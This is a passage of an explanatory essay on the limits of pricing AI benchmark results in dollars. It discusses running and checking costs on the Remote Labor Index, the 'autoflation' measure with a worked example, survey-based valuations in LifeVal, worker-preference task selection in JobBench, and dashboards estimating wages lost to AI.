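A test that prices a task by its payout credits the system with $200 in every case. In the first case, the shop makes no extra sales because the page would have worked anyway.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the cost of running an AI system, the potential value of the work, and the return on using the system. The return depends on how much effort people spend describing, checking and revising the work, and on the cost of repairing failures, maintaining the system and connecting it to existing software.

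These costs can use up nearly all the "earnings" of a system that usually fails. At launch, AI agents spent an average of $2.34 on each Remote Labor Index project, or about $560 for all 240. Checking each result once, for 11.4 minutes, would take about 46 hours and cost about $1,000 at the Index's implied rate of $22 an hour. If Manus's running costs were average, it would have about $150 left from its $1,720. Every other system would have lost money. A real client might need longer for each check, since the evaluators could compare each result with a freelancer's finished version.

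### Why the size of the total is arbitrary

If the Remote Labor Index had included twice as many similar projects, every system's dollar total would have roughly doubled without any change in ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $403,000 on SWE-Lancer is nearly three times the value of the whole Index, but this doesn't show which test it would do better on.

Dividing by the maximum solves this problem but leaves only a percentage. Converting that percentage into a dollar amount for the economy, for example by multiplying it by the $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's occupations earn each year, would require a task set that represents all their work.

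A test total also has no time period. A salary of $50,000 is for a year of work, whereas a test counts each task once. An AI system that can design one $200 logo might design a thousand more that week, or it might find no other client who wants one.

### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure that takes running costs into account. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of a fixed bundle of projects when clients use the cheapest acceptable method for each one. They compare it to the indices that track the price of a basket of goods. With Hᵢ for the human cost of project i and Aᵢ for the lowest cost among the AI systems that completed it,

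autoflation = 1 − Σ min(Hᵢ, Aᵢ) / Σ Hᵢ.

If no AI system completed a project, Aᵢ is infinite, so the client keeps the freelancer. Here is an invented bundle of three projects.

| Project | Freelancer | System A | System B | Cheapest acceptable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | $12 | $5 |
| Product video | $300 | Fails | $45 | $45 |
| Detailed 3D model | $600 | Fails | $700 | $600 |
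| **Total** | **$1,000** | | | **$650** |

Autoflation is 1 − 650 / 1,000 = 35%. System B completes every project, so its automation rate is 100% and it "earns" the full $1,000. But its 3D model costs more than the freelancer's, so System B doesn't make that project cheaper.

The Scale Labs leaderboard describes a "cost savings" measure that averages the percentage saved on each project. With the cheapest methods in the table, the savings are 95%, 85% and 0%, which average 60%. Autoflation is lower because the project with no saving is the most expensive.

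Based on the launch results, autoflation in October 2025 could have been at most 4.6%. That maximum assumes that no two systems completed the same project, so all $6,626 of their combined earnings counts. Manus's successes alone would have made the bundle about 1% cheaper.

Autoflation still leaves out the cost of finding out which method works. Suppose a client tries System A on all three projects and then System B on the video. System A's two failures cost $20 each, and checking each of the four results costs $15. These costs raise the total from $650 to $750 and reduce the saving from 35% to 25%.

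The measure also keeps the bundle and the freelancers' prices fixed. A fixed bundle would leave out the $8,100 that buyers in the logo example gained from logos they hadn't bought before. If freelancers cut their prices to compete, clients would save more than autoflation shows, but a smaller part of the saving would come from switching to AI.

Grading mistakes can accumulate too, because a project becomes cheaper as soon as any system passes. If evaluators wrongly passed 1% of deliverables that should have failed, and 15 systems independently submitted such work for a project, the chance that at least one would pass by mistake would be 14%. The researchers reduce this risk by re-examining every pass.

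### Asking people what help is worth

Household work rarely has a market price, so in *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would pay for help with it. LifeVal is OpenAI's test of AI systems on personal tasks such as managing finances, moving to a new apartment and finding childcare.

The researchers measured value by what people would pay rather than by how long an activity takes. Choosing health insurance takes little time but can have serious consequences, while sleeping takes hours and an AI system can't do it for anyone. They asked US consumers to imagine a digital assistant that never makes mistakes but can't do physical work. For each activity, respondents gave the most they would have paid for the assistant's help for all of 2025. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, the researchers kept the 1,826 who passed every comprehension and attention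 check.

The answers imply that Americans would pay about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 categories. Household activities and services account for $505 billion, and caring for others for $329 billion.

Willingness to pay is closer to a buyer's benefit than a price is. The first 100 logo buyers in the earlier example paid $20,000 but would have paid up to $30,000. But survey answers can be unreliable as a measure of it. The average answers for LifeVal's activities add up to about $6,360 per person a year, yet each respondent valued at most 30 activities, one at a time, so nobody had to decide whether they could afford the total. Respondents were also valuing a perfect assistant. One that completes half of the tasks might be worth much less than half as much if its owner had to check everything.

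The survey results agreed only moderately with outside measures such as household spending and wages, with an R² of about 0.4. Yang, Proehl and colleagues take this as a sign that willingness to pay captures something those measures miss. It could also mean that many respondents were guessing.

LifeVal uses the dollar amounts to decide which tasks to collect, not to calculate scores. A category with 2% of the total value had a target of 16 out of 800 tasks. The published results cover 169 tasks, and the score is the average result per task, so it does not measure money earned.

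### Choosing the work people want to hand over

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks mainly by economic value. They argue that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and $OneMillion-Bench amount to "a replacement story" because they test which paid work an AI system can produce on its own. JobBench instead starts with the work that professionals would most like to delegate.

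JobBench uses WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. Li and colleagues kept occupations and duties with an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale, then had experts help turn them into 130 tasks. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source material. One JobBench task is to compare water-quality records from several years and identify communities at risk, whereas a GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from sources someone has already assembled.

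The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, compared with 83.0% on GDPval. The two tests grade work too differently for this gap to show that the work people want to delegate is harder for AI.

Workers' preferences are useful for deciding which tools to build, but they don't determine whether those tools replace anyone. A data-entry worker may be glad to hand over the typing, and the employer may then decide it no longer needs the worker. Conversely, a company can use a wage-based test to find tasks where AI produces a first draft for a professional to correct, as in GDPval's "try once, then fix it" calculation.

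JobBench also takes economic value into account. After selecting occupations by workers' preferences, Li and colleagues ranked them by total wages. Its ratings have no unit that can be compared with a price, and a duty rated 4 isn't worth twice as much as one rated 2.

### From job cuts to lost wages

The Center for AI Safety, one of the developers of the Remote Labor Index, also has a dashboard that estimates wages lost to AI in each US state. The dashboard combines job cuts that companies attribute to AI with the average salaries of the workers affected. It does not convert the Index's automation rates into lost pay. The center's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) presents the two projects together but mentions the Index's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% only as background.

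Converting an Index score into job or pay losses would be hard to defend, because completing 15.8% of a set of freelance projects doesn't mean that 15.8% of workers lose their jobs or that everyone loses 15.8% of their pay.

The dashboard's calculation also depends on the large assumption that each lost job means a lost year of wages. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. At $90,000 a year, the Center's example of a software engineer's pay, 100,000 jobs represent $9 billion in annual wages. But some of those workers will soon find other jobs, and the dashboard leaves out re-employment, new jobs created by AI and productivity gains.

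Unemployment claims provide a partial check. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) uses them because they reflect laid-off workers who don't quickly move to a new job. It examines six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" layoffs. About 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge*.

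If 58% of the 100,000 workers were unemployed for six months and the rest lost no pay, the loss would be $2.6 billion instead of $9 billion. The true figure could be higher, because some people who don't claim benefits are still out of work, and others take new jobs at lower pay. Company announcements also miss people employers would have hired if not for AI. Even an accurate wage figure would measure the loss to workers rather than to the economy, since employers and their customers may gain some of the same money.

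### The case for keeping dollars

Despite these problems, dollar figures have practical advantages. Anyone can look up the government wages behind GDPval's prices and recalculate the prices with a different rate. A payout also has a firmer basis than a survey answer, because a client paid real money for the result.

Dollars are also the only unit here that an evaluator can compare directly with running costs. Autoflation would be impossible to calculate without prices.

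Brand and Burnham expect gains on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to accompany gains in real usefulness, mainly for AI systems that assist with separate tasks. A dollar score can be a good sign of such gains even if it predicts revenue poorly.

Evaluators can also measure how quickly their prices become outdated. Each year, they could advertise a random sample of the old projects again and let freelancers use any AI tools they like. If projects that once cost $10,000 in total now cost $6,000, the evaluators could report scores at both the old and new prices.
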